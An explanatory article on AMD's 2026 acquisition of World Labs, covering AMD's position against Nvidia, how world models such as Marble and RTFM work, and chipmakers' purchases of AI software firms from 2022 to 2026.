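# AMD's acquisition of World Labs

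## The two companies and the sale in brief

In 2026 Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), an American chipmaker, bought World Labs, a San Francisco start-up that builds AI models of three-dimensional environments, for about $8.2 billion, all in its own shares. The companies signed the agreement in late September, and World Labs (2026) announced it on September 28. On November 16, AMD said that the purchase was complete, as EconoTimes reported in *AMD Completes World Labs Acquisition, Expanding Its AI Research Team* (2026). Fei-Fei Li, World Labs' co-founder and chief executive, became AMD's chief scientist and an executive vice president, reporting to AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su.

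Li, a computer scientist, created ImageNet, a huge image database that helped make today's neural networks possible (Oreskovic, *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li*, 2026). Su, an electrical engineer, has run AMD since 2014 and chairs its board.

AMD makes hardware that other companies use to train and run AI models, and World Labs designs models. According to Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026), Li's researchers will continue their own model work inside AMD and also collaborate with its engineers, so that what they learn about new models can influence future chips, software and systems.

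### What AMD sells, and how far ahead Nvidia is

AMD's main products are two kinds of processor. A central processing unit (CPU) is the general-purpose chip that runs an operating system and ordinary programs. It has a modest number of powerful cores, each able to work through long, varied sequences of instructions. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that perform the same operation on many numbers at once. Engineers designed GPUs to draw images, which requires nearly the same calculation for every pixel. Neural networks also need this kind of arithmetic, because running one mostly involves multiplying very large grids of numbers.

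A neural network's behavior depends on its parameters, which are numbers set during training. A large network can have hundreds of billions of them. In training, the network receives an example and produces an output, and a program measures the error and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce it. Developers repeat this over enormous amounts of data, which for the largest models takes thousands of GPUs working together for weeks or months. Inference means running the finished model, with its parameters fixed, each time someone asks a question or requests a picture. A developer pays for training roughly once per model but keeps paying for inference as long as anyone uses it.

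A program's workload is the mix of calculations, memory use and data movement it requires of a chip. Training and inference are different workloads even when the model is the same. In training, GPUs process large batches of examples and then exchange results, so arithmetic speed and the links between chips are both important. When a chatbot answers one person, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory for every fragment of a word, so memory speed is often the limit. The difference is big enough to support separate products. Taalas, which AMD announced in August 2026 that it would buy, makes specialised chips for inference alone.

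Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips, and The Straits Times' *Nvidia rival AMD to buy industry pioneer’s AI start-up World Labs* (2026) describes AMD as a key challenger. AMD is much smaller, but its latest quarter was the largest and most profitable in its history, with revenue of $13.4 billion. Kovar's *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (2026) reports that data centers supplied $8.5 billion of that, or 64 percent, up from 47 percent a year earlier. The rest was $3.7 billion from PC and gaming chips and $1.1 billion from embedded systems, the computers inside other machines, according to *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Nvidia relies far more on data centers, which brought in about 93 percent of its revenue, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

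AMD's and NVIDIA's quarters cover different months. AMD's ended on September 26 (ServerNews, *Квартальная выручка AMD в ЦОД-сегменте взлетела вдвое*, 2026), and NVIDIA's ended on October 25.

| Latest quarter | AMD | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Closing date | September 26, 2026 | October 25, 2026 |
| Revenue | $13.4 billion | $115.8 billion |
| Growth in revenue over a year | 45% | 103% |
| Data center revenue | $8.5 billion | $107.6 billion |
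| Growth in data center revenue over a year | 97% | 110% |
| Gross margin (share of revenue left after the cost of making the products) | 54% | 74.8% |
| Net income | $2.4 billion | $65.3 billion |
| Company's revenue forecast for the next quarter | about $17 billion | about $130 billion |
| Sources | 凤凰网, ServerNews | NVIDIA, Xinhua |

Nvidia's revenue was about 8.7 times AMD's. Little of this gap is due to Nvidia's quarter ending a month later. Its sales were growing by 20 percent a quarter, or roughly 6 percent a month, so if its quarter had ended a month earlier, its revenue would still have been a little over eight times AMD's. The ratio had risen from about 6.2 a year before, even though AMD's revenue grew by 45 percent. If both companies' forecasts hold, the ratio should fall to about 7.6 in the following quarter.

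The profit gap between Nvidia and AMD is wider still, at 27 to one. (Some reports, including *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth* (Wheatley, 2026), put AMD's net income at $3.47 billion, but that figure leaves out certain costs, such as paying staff in shares.) At the quarter's rate of profit, AMD would take about ten months to earn the price of World Labs, while Nvidia would take eleven or twelve days.

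AMD's $8.5 billion data center total combines two businesses. One is AI GPUs, which AMD sells under the Instinct name and bundles in ready-made racks called Helios. The other is EPYC, its line of server CPUs, which have been selling very well. Wheatley attributes the strong CPU sales to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. The model behind an agent usually runs on GPUs or similar chips, but the browsing, file handling and other software that the agent starts runs on CPUs. Because AMD's total includes CPUs, Nvidia's lead in AI GPUs alone is probably larger than the 12.6 to one ratio between the two companies' data center totals.

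Still, AMD's GPU business has major customers. Su told analysts that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had all brought their first Helios racks online, Kovar reports. Four of those five build their own large AI models, mostly language models, while World Labs works on a different kind.

### What a world model is

A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, learns mainly from text. It is trained to predict the next fragment of a passage, which teaches it the patterns of writing. A world model learns from video, images and other records of physical space. It generates, reconstructs or predicts an environment, such as a 3D scene and how it looks or changes when someone moves or acts in it.

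Suppose someone photographs a living room from the doorway and wants to know how it looks from the window opposite. A language model can write a plausible description, but a world model has to produce the view itself. The sofa now hides a different part of the rug, the table shows its other side, and the light comes from behind the viewer instead of from the front. Geometry determines much of this. But the photograph doesn't show the wall around the doorway, which was behind the photographer, so the model has to fill in something likely. It should then keep that wall consistent, so that a viewer who crosses the room and turns round again sees the same one.

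The other aim is a model that can predict what happens over time. Oreskovic gives the example of predicting a ball's next bounce. Many people in the industry think humanoid robots will need this ability.

Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. World Labs' essay *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (June 2026) calls it one of the "most overloaded" terms in AI. People apply it to a video model that produces beautiful but physically impossible flames, a language model that improvises a playable game, and a conventional physics program that simulates combustion correctly. A robotics newsletter, *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #5*, also notes that what counts as a world model can be confusing.

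World Labs explains the different kinds of world models with a diagram from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error. An agent, such as a robot reaching for a cup, takes an action that changes the state of the world. The state is the full description of what is there, including the cup's position, weight and speed. The robot can't access the state directly. It gets an observation, such as a camera image showing one side of the cup, and uses it to choose its next action. Textbooks call this loop a partially observable Markov decision process. The idea that minds reason with small-scale models of reality is older, and World Labs traces it to the psychologist Kenneth Craik in 1943. The essay then divides world models by which part of the loop they output.

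Renderers output observations, as pixels for people to look at. Google's Genie 3 is a renderer that draws an explorable scene frame by frame as the user moves, and World Labs' RTFM works in a similar way. The main requirement is that the picture looks right. A renderer has no explicit 3D structure behind its frames, so a city that looks flawless in an aerial shot may become incoherent when the viewer tries to drive through it.

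Simulators output the state, or as much of it as a computer program needs for its calculations. The essay's example is Marble, a World Labs product that turns text, images, video or a rough spatial sketch into a 3D scene. Marble outputs the scene as Gaussian splats, which are many small, soft, coloured blobs that a computer can draw quickly from any viewpoint. It also outputs a collision mesh, a plain surface model that a physics program uses to calculate which objects collide. Architects can inspect the scene, and developers can train a robot's control software in it.

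Planners output actions. For example, a vision-language-action model takes a camera image and a written instruction and returns the movements a robot should make. World Labs says almost all the impressive robot demonstrations of the past two years took place in tightly controlled laboratories, with few objects and short tasks.

Calling a planner a "world model" also stretches the term furthest. Reinforcement-learning researchers usually call the part of a system that picks actions a policy, and use "world model" only for the part that predicts an action's results. This narrower usage suits World Labs' products better, since neither RTFM nor Marble decides what a robot should do. The meaning of "simulator" isn't settled either: in the robotics newsletter it means only a program that engineers write by hand, while World Labs defines a simulator by its output, so it can count a trained model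 like Marble.

In the essay, World Labs ranks simulators as the most consequential of the three. It argues that a model with the right geometry and physics can derive from them both how a scene looks and what an action will do to it, which a model that only draws pixels or only picks movements cannot do. World Labs has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and the essay mentions work that points the other way. Several robotics laboratories have used video models, which are renderers, to build systems that predict the coming frames and the robot's next action together. If that approach works outside the laboratory, robots may not need explicit geometry. World Labs says it is so far little more than a proof of concept.

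Simulators also have less training data than renderers. Renderers can train on internet video, while 3D data with exact geometry and material properties is orders of magnitude scarcer. A generated room can also look correct when its scale is wrong or its surfaces pass through one another. A person may never notice these errors, but a physics program will compute wrong results from them, and a robot trained in that room will learn from those results.

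## Chipmakers' purchases of AI software and model firms, 2022 to 2026

World Labs came late in a run of about a dozen acquisitions by AMD since 2022. Most of these companies wrote software or designed hardware. Only one, the Finnish firm Silo AI, had trained its own large models. Nvidia, Qualcomm and Intel also bought AI companies in this period. All four chipmakers bought software firms, although they earn nearly all their money from hardware.

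### Why chipmakers buy software

A GPU can run only its own low-level instructions, and few AI developers write those by hand. They write in a language such as Python, usually with PyTorch, a free toolkit that breaks a model into operations such as multiplying two grids of numbers. For each operation, PyTorch calls a kernel, a short program tuned for a particular family of chips. A chipmaker's software platform consists of these kernels, the compilers that translate code into chip instructions, and tools for finding errors. Nvidia released its platform, CUDA, in 2007, and AMD released its equivalent, ROCm, in 2016.

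Kernels can greatly affect how fast the same chip runs. For example, a model may have to multiply some numbers, add a constant to each result and set any negative results to zero. Three separate kernels would each read the numbers from memory and write them back, for a total of six transfers. A single combined kernel reads the numbers once, does all three steps on the chip and writes the results once. Moving data often takes longer than the arithmetic, so the combined kernel may finish in less than half the time. A customer with only the slow kernels needs more GPUs for the same work, so a chip with a low price can end up costing more. If an operation has no working kernel, the model won't run.

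Nvidia had a nine-year head start, and developers have written an enormous amount of CUDA code. ROCm includes HIP, a programming language so similar to CUDA's that a tool can convert much of this code automatically, but the converted code may run slowly. For example, Nvidia's GPUs calculate in lockstep groups of 32, while AMD's Instinct chips use groups of 64, so code tuned for groups of 32 can leave part of an AMD chip idle. Many developers optimize their programs specifically for Nvidia's hardware (SiliconANGLE, 2025). They have little reason to repeat that work for a chip with few users, which makes it harder for the chip to gain users.

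AMD has tried to get around this problem by publishing ROCm's code. A customer's engineers can fix a slow kernel themselves instead of waiting for AMD, and other customers can then use the fix. Nvidia's comparable software is largely closed and works only with Nvidia GPUs, according to IT Pro's *AMD’s acquisition spree continues with $665 million deal for Silo AI*.

### How far ROCm had come by late 2026

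The largest AI developers now use AMD's GPUs. Besides the five customers Su named in November, AMD (2026) lists the cloud companies Cirrascale, HUMAIN, Tensorwave and Vultr among those deploying its Helios racks. In July, Anthropic agreed to install up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's MI450 GPUs, starting with the first gigawatt in the first half of 2027 (AMD, 2026). Anthropic probably wouldn't commit to so many chips if it expected its models to run badly on them.

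These orders probably make ROCm look better than it is for everyone else, though. AMD promised in the same agreement to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, so the quality of the software wasn't the only reason to order. A laboratory of that size can also employ engineers to write kernels for the few models it runs, while a small company with an unusual model has to rely on what ROCm provides.

In July 2026, AMD launched ROCm.ai, a platform that combines AI coding assistants, deployment tools and automatic optimization to make development easier. AMD reports that it makes inference up to 3.3 times faster, according to Chen (2026), in *AMD launches ROCm.ai to accelerate agentic AI development*. If the gain comes from software alone, programs that sped up this much had been running at less than a third of the speed the chips could deliver, which suggests that ROCm had been far behind. Chen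 still describes CUDA as dominant.

AI models that write code may help AMD more than any of its purchases. Under their July agreement, AMD and Anthropic will use Claude, Anthropic's model, to optimize programs for Instinct GPUs and speed up work on ROCm. The advantage of Nvidia's CUDA comes from years of programmers' work, and it shrinks if a model can convert and tune the same code in hours. Nvidia can use such models too, but AMD has more to gain because it is behind. As of late 2026, ROCm was good enough for the biggest AI laboratories, but most smaller developers probably still found CUDA easier to use.

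### AMD's purchases before World Labs

AMD's largest purchase by far was Xilinx, for $50 billion in 2022 (Lilly, 2026, *AMD To Buy Fei-Fei Li's World Labs For $8.2B*). AMD paid in its own shares, so the price rose with them from about $35 billion when the companies signed the deal in 2020. Xilinx made chips for products such as cars and telephone networks, with circuits that customers can rearrange after manufacture. It now forms most of AMD's embedded business, where revenue fell from $5.3 billion in 2023 to $3.5 billion in 2025, according to AMD's annual report for 2025. Vamsi Boppana, who now runs AMD's AI group, came from Xilinx. Several of the teams that AMD later bought joined that group.

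In 2023 AMD bought two software firms, Mipsology and Nod.ai, according to CRN's *9 AMD Acquisitions Fueling Its AI Rivalry With Nvidia*. Nod.ai's engineers maintained several of the open-source compilers that translate AI models into chip instructions. When it announced the purchase, AMD (2023) said that Nod.ai's SHARK software reduced the need to tune each model by hand for each chip. AMD didn't disclose the price, but its accounts list a combined $134 million for all the businesses it bought that year, so Nod.ai must have cost less. Nod.ai's chief executive, Anush Elangovan, went on to lead AMD's work on AI software.

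The closest precedent for AMD's acquisition of World Labs is its purchase of Silo AI in August 2024 for $665 million in cash. Silo was based in Helsinki and had about 300 AI scientists and engineers, so AMD paid roughly $2.2 million per person. It trained its own language models, Poro and Viking, which specialize in Nordic and other European languages. It trained them on LUMI, a Finnish supercomputer with more than 12,000 AMD GPUs, according to AMD (2024). Few outside teams had as much experience training large models on AMD's chips.

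Silo built AI systems for companies such as Allianz, Philips and Unilever, and AMD wanted it to help more customers adopt AI on AMD hardware. AMD's accounts suggest that it bought Silo mainly for its employees. AMD valued Silo's identifiable intangible assets, such as technology and customer contracts, at only $19 million. It recorded another $577 million as goodwill, the part of the price that can't be assigned to specific assets, and attributed it to Silo's workforce.

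ZT Systems, which designed and built servers for large cloud companies, appears much more expensive. AMD agreed in 2024 to pay up to $4.9 billion and recorded a price of $4.4 billion on completion in March 2025. But AMD wanted only the design engineers and sold the factories to the manufacturer Sanmina that October. CRN's *AMD Paid $36M On Smaller Acquisitions This Year* (2025) puts that sale at $3 billion, including up to $450 million that Sanmina will pay only if it meets certain conditions.

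AMD's net cost for the engineers was about $300 million, estimated from figures in the annual report. AMD paid about $4.5 billion for ZT in cash and shares, including a final payment in October, and ZT had $1.5 billion of cash in its accounts. AMD received nearly $1.6 billion from Sanmina when it sold the factories, net of the cash that went with them, and the factories generated another $1.2 billion in cash while AMD owned them. Later payments from Sanmina could reduce the net cost to nothing. The engineers helped AMD develop complete racks of GPUs, which CRN credits with helping to win OpenAI as a customer.

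AMD made several much smaller purchases in 2025. In May it bought Enosemi, an existing outside partner that designs chips that send data as light (AMD, 2025). Such chips can speed up the links between GPUs. A week later it bought Brium, a compiler firm whose software lets AI programs run on non-Nvidia GPUs without being rewritten. AMD (2025) said the software would make developers less dependent on specific hardware.

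AMD also hired most of the staff of Untether AI, a designer of inference chips. Some reports call this an acquisition, but according to Techzine's *AMD makes third acquisition in eight days as feeding frenzy continues*, AMD didn't buy the company, which then closed.

In November 2025 AMD bought the start-up MK1. CRN Asia's *AMD buys AI startup led by Neuralink veterans in ongoing acquisition spree* describes MK1 as led by former employees of Neuralink, a brain-implant company. MK1's program, Flywheel, runs trained models quickly on AMD's chips. It was already processing more than a trillion tokens, or word fragments, a day, according to Latham & Watkins (2025), the law firm that advised AMD. AMD had spent $36 million on small purchases by the end of September 2025 and $90 million by the end of the year, so MK1 probably cost at most the difference of $54 million.

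AMD's first purchase of 2026 was MEXT, in June. MEXT's software addresses a shortage of DRAM, the fast, expensive memory that holds a program's working data. It uses AI predictions to make flash storage, which is slower and cheaper, behave more like DRAM, according to Asianet Newsable's *AMD wants flash to behave like DRAM*. If the software correctly predicts which data a program will use next, it can move that data into DRAM beforehand. A data center can then run larger programs without buying as much DRAM.

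Taalas, which AMD agreed to buy in August, builds the parameters of one trained model into a chip's circuits. This removes most of the memory traffic that slows inference on ordinary chips. Its first chip, HC1, runs Meta's Llama 3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, and Taalas says the chip produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user. Jon Peddie Research's *AMD buys Taalas and a very different idea about AI inference* calls the design a trade of flexibility for efficiency. A customer who wants a different model needs different chips. HC1 is also close to the largest size that chip factories can print in one piece, so at the same density, a model with 400 billion parameters would fill about 50 chips of that size.

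AMD's purchase of Taalas closed on November 17, 2026, four days after the World Labs sale. AMD's quarterly report gives a price of about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, of which up to $1.4 billion is conditional, according to 박 (2026), *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*. Even the guaranteed part, about $1.5 billion, is nearly seven times the $219 million Taalas had raised from investors. AMD plans to combine the technology with its GPUs, so a customer could use Taalas's circuits for a model in heavy, steady demand and GPUs for everything else.

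### Nvidia, Qualcomm and Intel

Nvidia already had the leading tools for programming a single GPU, and several of the companies it bought worked on managing thousands at once. In 2024 it bought Run:ai, an Israeli firm whose software divides a company's GPUs among its teams so that fewer sit idle, for a reported $700 million. In 2025 it bought Lepton AI, which rented out GPUs from cloud companies, and turned it into a marketplace where developers can find available chips.

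In December 2025 Nvidia also bought SchedMD, the main developer of Slurm, a free program that schedules jobs on large computer clusters. Many supercomputers use Slurm, including LUMI, the AMD-based machine on which Silo AI trained its models. Nvidia promised to keep Slurm open and usable with other companies' chips, but AMD's customers, many of whom use Slurm every day, now depend on Nvidia to maintain it.

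Nvidia's other software purchases in 2025 were more like AMD's. Nvidia bought CentML, a Canadian start-up that made models run faster on a given chip, and Gretel, which generated artificial data for training models when real data was scarce or private.

In December 2025, Nvidia made the largest of its recent deals, agreeing to license inference technology from the chip designer Groq for a reported $20 billion and hiring Groq's founder and other senior staff. Three months later it presented a processor based on the technology, the Groq 3, according to SiliconANGLE. The deal wasn't formally a purchase, and Groq remained a separate company. Nvidia had good reason to avoid a full takeover, since regulators' opposition had forced it in February 2022 to abandon its biggest attempted purchase, a $40 billion deal for the chip designer Arm.

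In 2025 Qualcomm, which mainly makes phone chips, bought Edge Impulse, whose tools help engineers fit small AI models into devices such as sensors and cameras. That year it also bought MovianAI, the generative AI division of the Vietnamese laboratory VinAI. MovianAI's researchers developed models, so Qualcomm, like AMD, had bought a model laboratory before the World Labs sale.

Intel made its main software purchases in 2022. It bought Codeplay, a Scottish compiler firm that works on SYCL, an open alternative to CUDA. It also bought Granulate, whose software makes programs run more efficiently on cloud servers, for a reported $650 million. Late in 2025 Intel negotiated to buy SambaNova, an AI chip designer, but the talks stalled and Intel joined a funding round for the company instead.

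### The purchases compared

The table sorts these purchases by what the buyer mainly obtained. ZT Systems fits only loosely under chip technology, since its engineers design servers and racks. MK1 could also count as cluster software, because its program serves models to many users at once.

| Kind | Company | Buyer | Year | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip technology | Xilinx | AMD | 2022 | about $50 billion |
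| | ZT Systems | AMD | 2025 | $4.4 billion; about $0.3 billion after resale of factories |
| | Enosemi | AMD | 2025 | at most $36 million |
| | Untether AI (staff only) | AMD | 2025 | undisclosed |
| | Groq (license and staff) | Nvidia | 2025 | reported $20 billion |
| | Taalas | AMD | 2026 | about $2.9 billion, partly conditional |
| Developer tools | Codeplay | Intel | 2022 | undisclosed |
| | Mipsology | AMD | 2023 | under $134 million |
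| | Nod.ai | AMD | 2023 | under $134 million |
| | Brium | AMD | 2025 | at most $36 million |
| | MK1 | AMD | 2025 | probably at most $54 million |
| | CentML | Nvidia | 2025 | undisclosed |
| | Gretel | Nvidia | 2025 | undisclosed |
| | Edge Impulse | Qualcomm | 2025 | undisclosed |
| Cloud or cluster software | Granulate | Intel | 2022 | reported $650 million |
| | Run:ai | Nvidia | 2024 | reported $700 million |
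| | Lepton AI | Nvidia | 2025 | undisclosed |
| | SchedMD | Nvidia | 2025 | undisclosed |
| | MEXT | AMD | 2026 | undisclosed |
| Model laboratories | Silo AI | AMD | 2024 | $665 million |
| | MovianAI | Qualcomm | 2025 | undisclosed |
| | World Labs | AMD | 2026 | about $8.2 billion |

Chipmakers were buying AI software steadily well before the World Labs deal. AMD bought three companies in 2026 and four in 2025, when it also hired Untether's staff, so the number of its purchases doesn't suggest a new trend. McCallion (2026), in *AMD to acquire another AI software firm, World Labs*, counts World Labs as the second purchase AMD had announced in 2026. That count leaves out MEXT, perhaps because AMD announced that purchase as already complete. Nvidia's software purchases date mostly from 2024 and 2025.

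AMD's purchases in 2026 totaled about $11.1 billion, plus an unknown amount for MEXT, up from $134 million in 2023 and about $4.5 billion in 2025, most of which it recovered. World Labs and Taalas account for nearly all of the 2026 total, and two large deals in one year are weak evidence of a lasting change.

AMD could also afford much more because its share price had risen more than fivefold since it completed the ZT purchase. *AMD, '월드랩스' 인수 완료…페이페이 리 앞세워 '피지컬 AI' 공략* (권, 2026) reports that AMD issued 14,978,322 shares for World Labs. Those shares amount to less than 1 percent of the company. At the share price of March 2025, $8.2 billion would have required about 79 million shares, or nearly 5 percent.

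World Labs cost twelve times as much as Silo AI and more than any software firm in the table whose price is known. Chipmakers had already bought two other model developers, Silo AI and MovianAI. AMD bought Silo AI so that its engineers could help customers build AI systems on AMD's existing chips, while World Labs' researchers are to continue their own work and influence the design of future chips. AMD bought Nod.ai and Brium to make its chips easier to program, which World Labs' work won't directly do. In *AMD agrees to buy World Labs to fill out its AI stack*, Singal (2026) expected the purchase to narrow Nvidia's lead only "a little".

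Chipmakers more often invest in leading model laboratories, as AMD did in Anthropic, than buy them. One reason is that the largest laboratories are worth far more than $8.2 billion. Another is that these laboratories are customers. If AMD owned a competitor of Anthropic and OpenAI, both would have a reason to buy their chips elsewhere. World Labs competes less with AMD's biggest customers, because its main product generates 3D scenes and they mostly sell language models.

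## World Labs from its founding to August 2026

Fei-Fei Li founded World Labs in early 2024 with Justin Johnson, Ben Mildenhall and Christoph Lassner, three researchers in computer vision and graphics. Johnson had been one of Li's doctoral students at Stanford. Mildenhall had co-invented neural radiance fields (NeRF), a 2020 method in which a neural network learns a scene from photographs and draws it from new angles. Lassner had built Pulsar, a program that draws scenes as large numbers of soft spheres, an approach similar to the Gaussian splats that World Labs' products later used.

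On September 13, 2024, World Labs announced that it had raised $230 million to build "large world models" (PYMNTS, *World Labs Raises $230 Million to Build Spatially Intelligent AI*). The venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz, NEA and Radical Ventures led the investment. The money came in two rounds that reportedly valued the company at more than $1 billion, though World Labs declined to give a figure (Silicon UK, *Pioneering Researcher Raises $230m For ‘Spatial’ AI Start-Up*). The company had 20 employees and no product, so the reported valuation was probably based mostly on the founders' earlier research.

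The venture arms of AMD, Intel and Nvidia also invested, according to The Decoder's *Startup founded by godmother of AI aims to give machines true 3D*. AMD dates its first investment to World Labs' Series B, presumably the second of the two rounds. World Labs' *About Us* lists Samsung, which makes memory chips, as an investor without giving a date. All four companies had a reason to get to know World Labs early, because a successful model developer buys or rents many chips.

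### How Marble turns a photograph into a scene

World Labs showed its first generated worlds on December 2, 2024. Its system turned a single picture into a 3D scene that visitors to its website could explore with a keyboard and mouse. The company argued in a post, quoted in Entrepreneur's *‘Something Previously Impossible’*, that generating in 3D gives more control and consistency than generating images or video. But visitors could move only a few virtual meters, and the scenes had visible glitches, according to The Decoder's *AI startup creates walkable 3D worlds from single photos, with limitations*.

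The company released a test version of Marble, a better model, in September 2025. World Labs' *Generating Bigger and Better Worlds* (2025) describes larger scenes, more visual styles and cleaner geometry, which let a viewer look behind things in the original picture. Marble made environments, and World Labs warned that it wasn't designed for pictures centered on a person or an animal.

Marble's scenes consist of Gaussian splats, which are semi-transparent ellipsoids, each with a position, a width in each of three directions, a rotation, an opacity and a color. A detailed scene needs millions of them. A program usually works out the splats from dozens or hundreds of photographs of a real place. It starts with a rough cloud of points, draws the scene, compares the drawing with the photographs and adjusts the splats until the drawing matches. This doesn't work with one photograph, because splats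 that match it perfectly can still look wrong from other viewpoints.

World Labs hadn't disclosed Marble's architecture when it released the test version, according to TechTalks' *World Labs lays out its vision for world models with new Marble model* (2025). Still, the task determines most of what the model has to do.

The model first has to estimate how far away everything in the photograph is. A photograph records the direction of each object but not its distance. Suppose a lamp appears 200 pixels to the right of the center, in a picture taken with a focal length equivalent to 1,000 pixels. If the lamp is 3 meters in front of the camera, it stands 0.6 meters to the right (3 × 200/1,000). If it is 6 meters in front, it stands 1.2 meters to the right and must be twice as large. Both lamps would produce the same picture, so the model has to estimate which is more likely, based on what it learned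 in training about lamps and rooms.

Then it has to invent what the camera didn't capture, such as the back of the sofa and the wall behind the photographer. TechTalks notes that the scene loses detail farther from the original image, where the model has less information. According to World Labs, Atlas, its September 2026 model, generates new views of the scene and estimates their depth at the same time. Marble may have worked similarly.

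The model can place the splats once it has colors and distances for the whole scene. A plain wall needs only a few large splats, while a bookshelf needs many small ones.

Finally, the viewer's own computer or phone draws the scene. World Labs' *Streaming 3DGS worlds on the web* (2026) describes the usual method, called the painter's algorithm. The program sorts the splats by distance and paints them from farthest to nearest, so that near ones cover far ones. Each splat is most opaque at its center and fades outwards along a bell curve, or Gaussian, which gives Gaussian splatting its name. If a red splat in front of a blue wall is 60 percent opaque at its center, the pixel there becomes 60 percent red and 40 percent blue. One standard deviation from the center, the splat is only about 36 percent opaque, so more of the wall shows through.

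When the viewer moves, the program sorts and draws the same splats again. Parts of the scene can't change while they are out of view, because the model finished generating the scene before the viewer entered it. Exploring the scene also uses almost none of World Labs' computing power.

### RTFM and frame-by-frame generation

In October 2025 World Labs previewed the Real-Time Frame Model (RTFM), which generates a new picture each time the viewer moves, rather than storing splats.

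World Labs' *RTFM* (2025) describes the RTFM model as an autoregressive diffusion transformer. A transformer is the type of neural network behind most language models. "Autoregressive" means that RTFM generates video one frame at a time, using the earlier frames, and "diffusion" means that it makes each frame by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. World Labs trained RTFM on a large amount of video to predict the next frame from the previous ones. In training, it learned to draw shadows and reflections, which programmers of ordinary 3D graphics have to handle with special rules.

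Such models tend to lose the details of places the viewer has left. If a viewer leaves a kitchen, walks round the garden and comes back, the model can draw the same kitchen only by using the earlier kitchen frames. But if it uses every earlier frame, each new one takes longer to produce than the last. RTFM therefore stores each frame with its pose, meaning the camera's position and direction, and retrieves only the frames with nearby poses to draw a new view. When the viewer returns to the kitchen, RTFM no longer uses the garden frames, so the work per frame stays roughly constant however long the visit lasts.

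The preview ran on a single H100, an Nvidia data center GPU. This was an achievement because World Labs calculated that a straightforward design would have to generate more than 100,000 tokens a second to produce sharp 4K video at 60 frames a second. Remembering an hour-long visit would also require keeping more than 100 million tokens in context.

Marble needs a powerful GPU only to generate a scene, which people then explore on their own devices. RTFM needs one for as long as someone is looking, so a thousand users could occupy a thousand H100s. Users can also export Marble's scenes to other programs, such as game engines, which need shapes and not just pictures. RTFM's advantage is that it learns directly from video, which is plentiful, and World Labs expected it to keep improving as it got larger. Both systems' scenes were static, and World Labs left moving scenes for later versions of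 RTFM.

### Marble on sale

Marble became generally available on November 12, 2025. It had a free plan and paid plans at $20, $35 and $95 a month, according to Particle's *World Labs Launches Marble, a Public World Model*.

The new version gave users more control over what Marble generated. They could supply several pictures, such as the front and back of a room, or a short video of a real place. An experimental tool called Chisel let them arrange boxes and walls in 3D and describe a style in words, so the same arrangement could become an art museum or a Scandinavian bedroom. Users could also replace objects, enlarge a scene where its edges broke down, and join several scenes together.

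World Labs' *Marble* (2025) lists splats, triangle meshes and video as export formats for a scene. Most 3D software works with meshes, which represent surfaces as connected triangles. Marble could produce a simple mesh for collisions and a detailed one for display. It could also add rising smoke or flowing water to an exported video, though the 3D scene itself stayed still.

World Labs' product and funding announcements don't include revenue or user numbers. Subscriptions probably weren't a large business yet, since even 100,000 customers on the $20-a-month plan would have brought in only $24 million a year.

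### World Labs' models on AMD's chips

By the end of 2025, World Labs had begun running its models on Instinct GPUs from AMD, which was already an investor. Li described the work on January 5, 2026, on stage with Lisa Su at CES, the consumer electronics fair in Las Vegas.

Li's team had taken a few pictures of AMD's Silicon Valley office with ordinary phones, without asking permission. Marble turned them into a 3D model and then redecorated it in several styles, including an Egyptian one that Li particularly liked. The team had done the same with the Venetian hotel the day before.

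In Rev's transcript *AMD at CES 2026*, Li said that a real-time frame model, evidently RTFM or a version of it, was running on an AMD chip in under a week. Over the next few weeks, the two companies' engineers and tools made it more than four times faster. Zhang (2026) identifies the chip as the MI325X, but attributes the speedup to Marble.

Moving a model from Nvidia's chips to AMD's in a week is quick, which suggests that ROCm could already run most of what the model needed. The fourfold speedup means the first version ran at less than a quarter of the speed the engineers later got from the same chip, a common problem for programs without kernels tuned for AMD's hardware. Li didn't compare the final speed with an Nvidia GPU's, so the figure doesn't show which company's chip ran the model faster.

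The MI325X did have one clear advantage for this kind of model, which was its 256 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 on the H100. A frame model can use the extra memory to keep more earlier frames. Li told the audience that spatial intelligence needs "enormous memory" as well as fast inference. She also looked forward to training larger models on AMD's next generation, the MI450.

### The World API, the $1 billion round and Spark 2.0

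On January 21, 2026, World Labs opened Marble to other companies' software through the World API (application programming interface). A developer's program sends text, pictures or video and gets back a complete 3D scene. This takes about five minutes, according to eWeek's *World Models Just Got Their GPT-2 Moment*.

World Labs' *Announcing the World API* (2026) names several early customers. Escape.ai used the API to turn films into spaces viewers could enter. Preview, a program for filmmakers, let directors walk through a generated set to choose camera angles, and Fenestra let architects turn sketches into rooms their clients could explore. Robotics developers could load the scenes into physics simulators such as Nvidia's Isaac Sim.

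That month Bloomberg reported that World Labs was discussing new funding at a valuation of about $5 billion. On February 18 World Labs (2026) announced that it had raised $1 billion, more than four times what it had raised before. It didn't disclose a valuation, according to Reuters' *Fei-Fei Li's World Labs Raises $1 Billion for Spatial Intelligence Development*. At the reported $5 billion valuation, the new investors would have received about a fifth of the company if that figure included their money, or about a sixth if it didn't.

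AMD and Nvidia both invested again. The largest known contribution was $200 million from Autodesk, which makes software that architects and engineers use to design buildings and products. Autodesk also became an adviser to World Labs, CGTN (2026) reports. Autodesk's chief executive, Andrew Anagnost, expected the two companies to work together on research and models, according to Frontier Enterprise's *World Labs musters $1 billion in fresh funds*.

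AMD Ventures, AMD's investment arm, didn't disclose how much it invested. AMD's *Investing in World Labs* (2026), published in March, said that World Labs would expand its computing on Instinct GPUs. The two companies would also optimize World Labs' models for those chips and work with cloud providers to find customers. AMD was by then an investor, a supplier and a sales partner of World Labs, though Nvidia remained an investor too.

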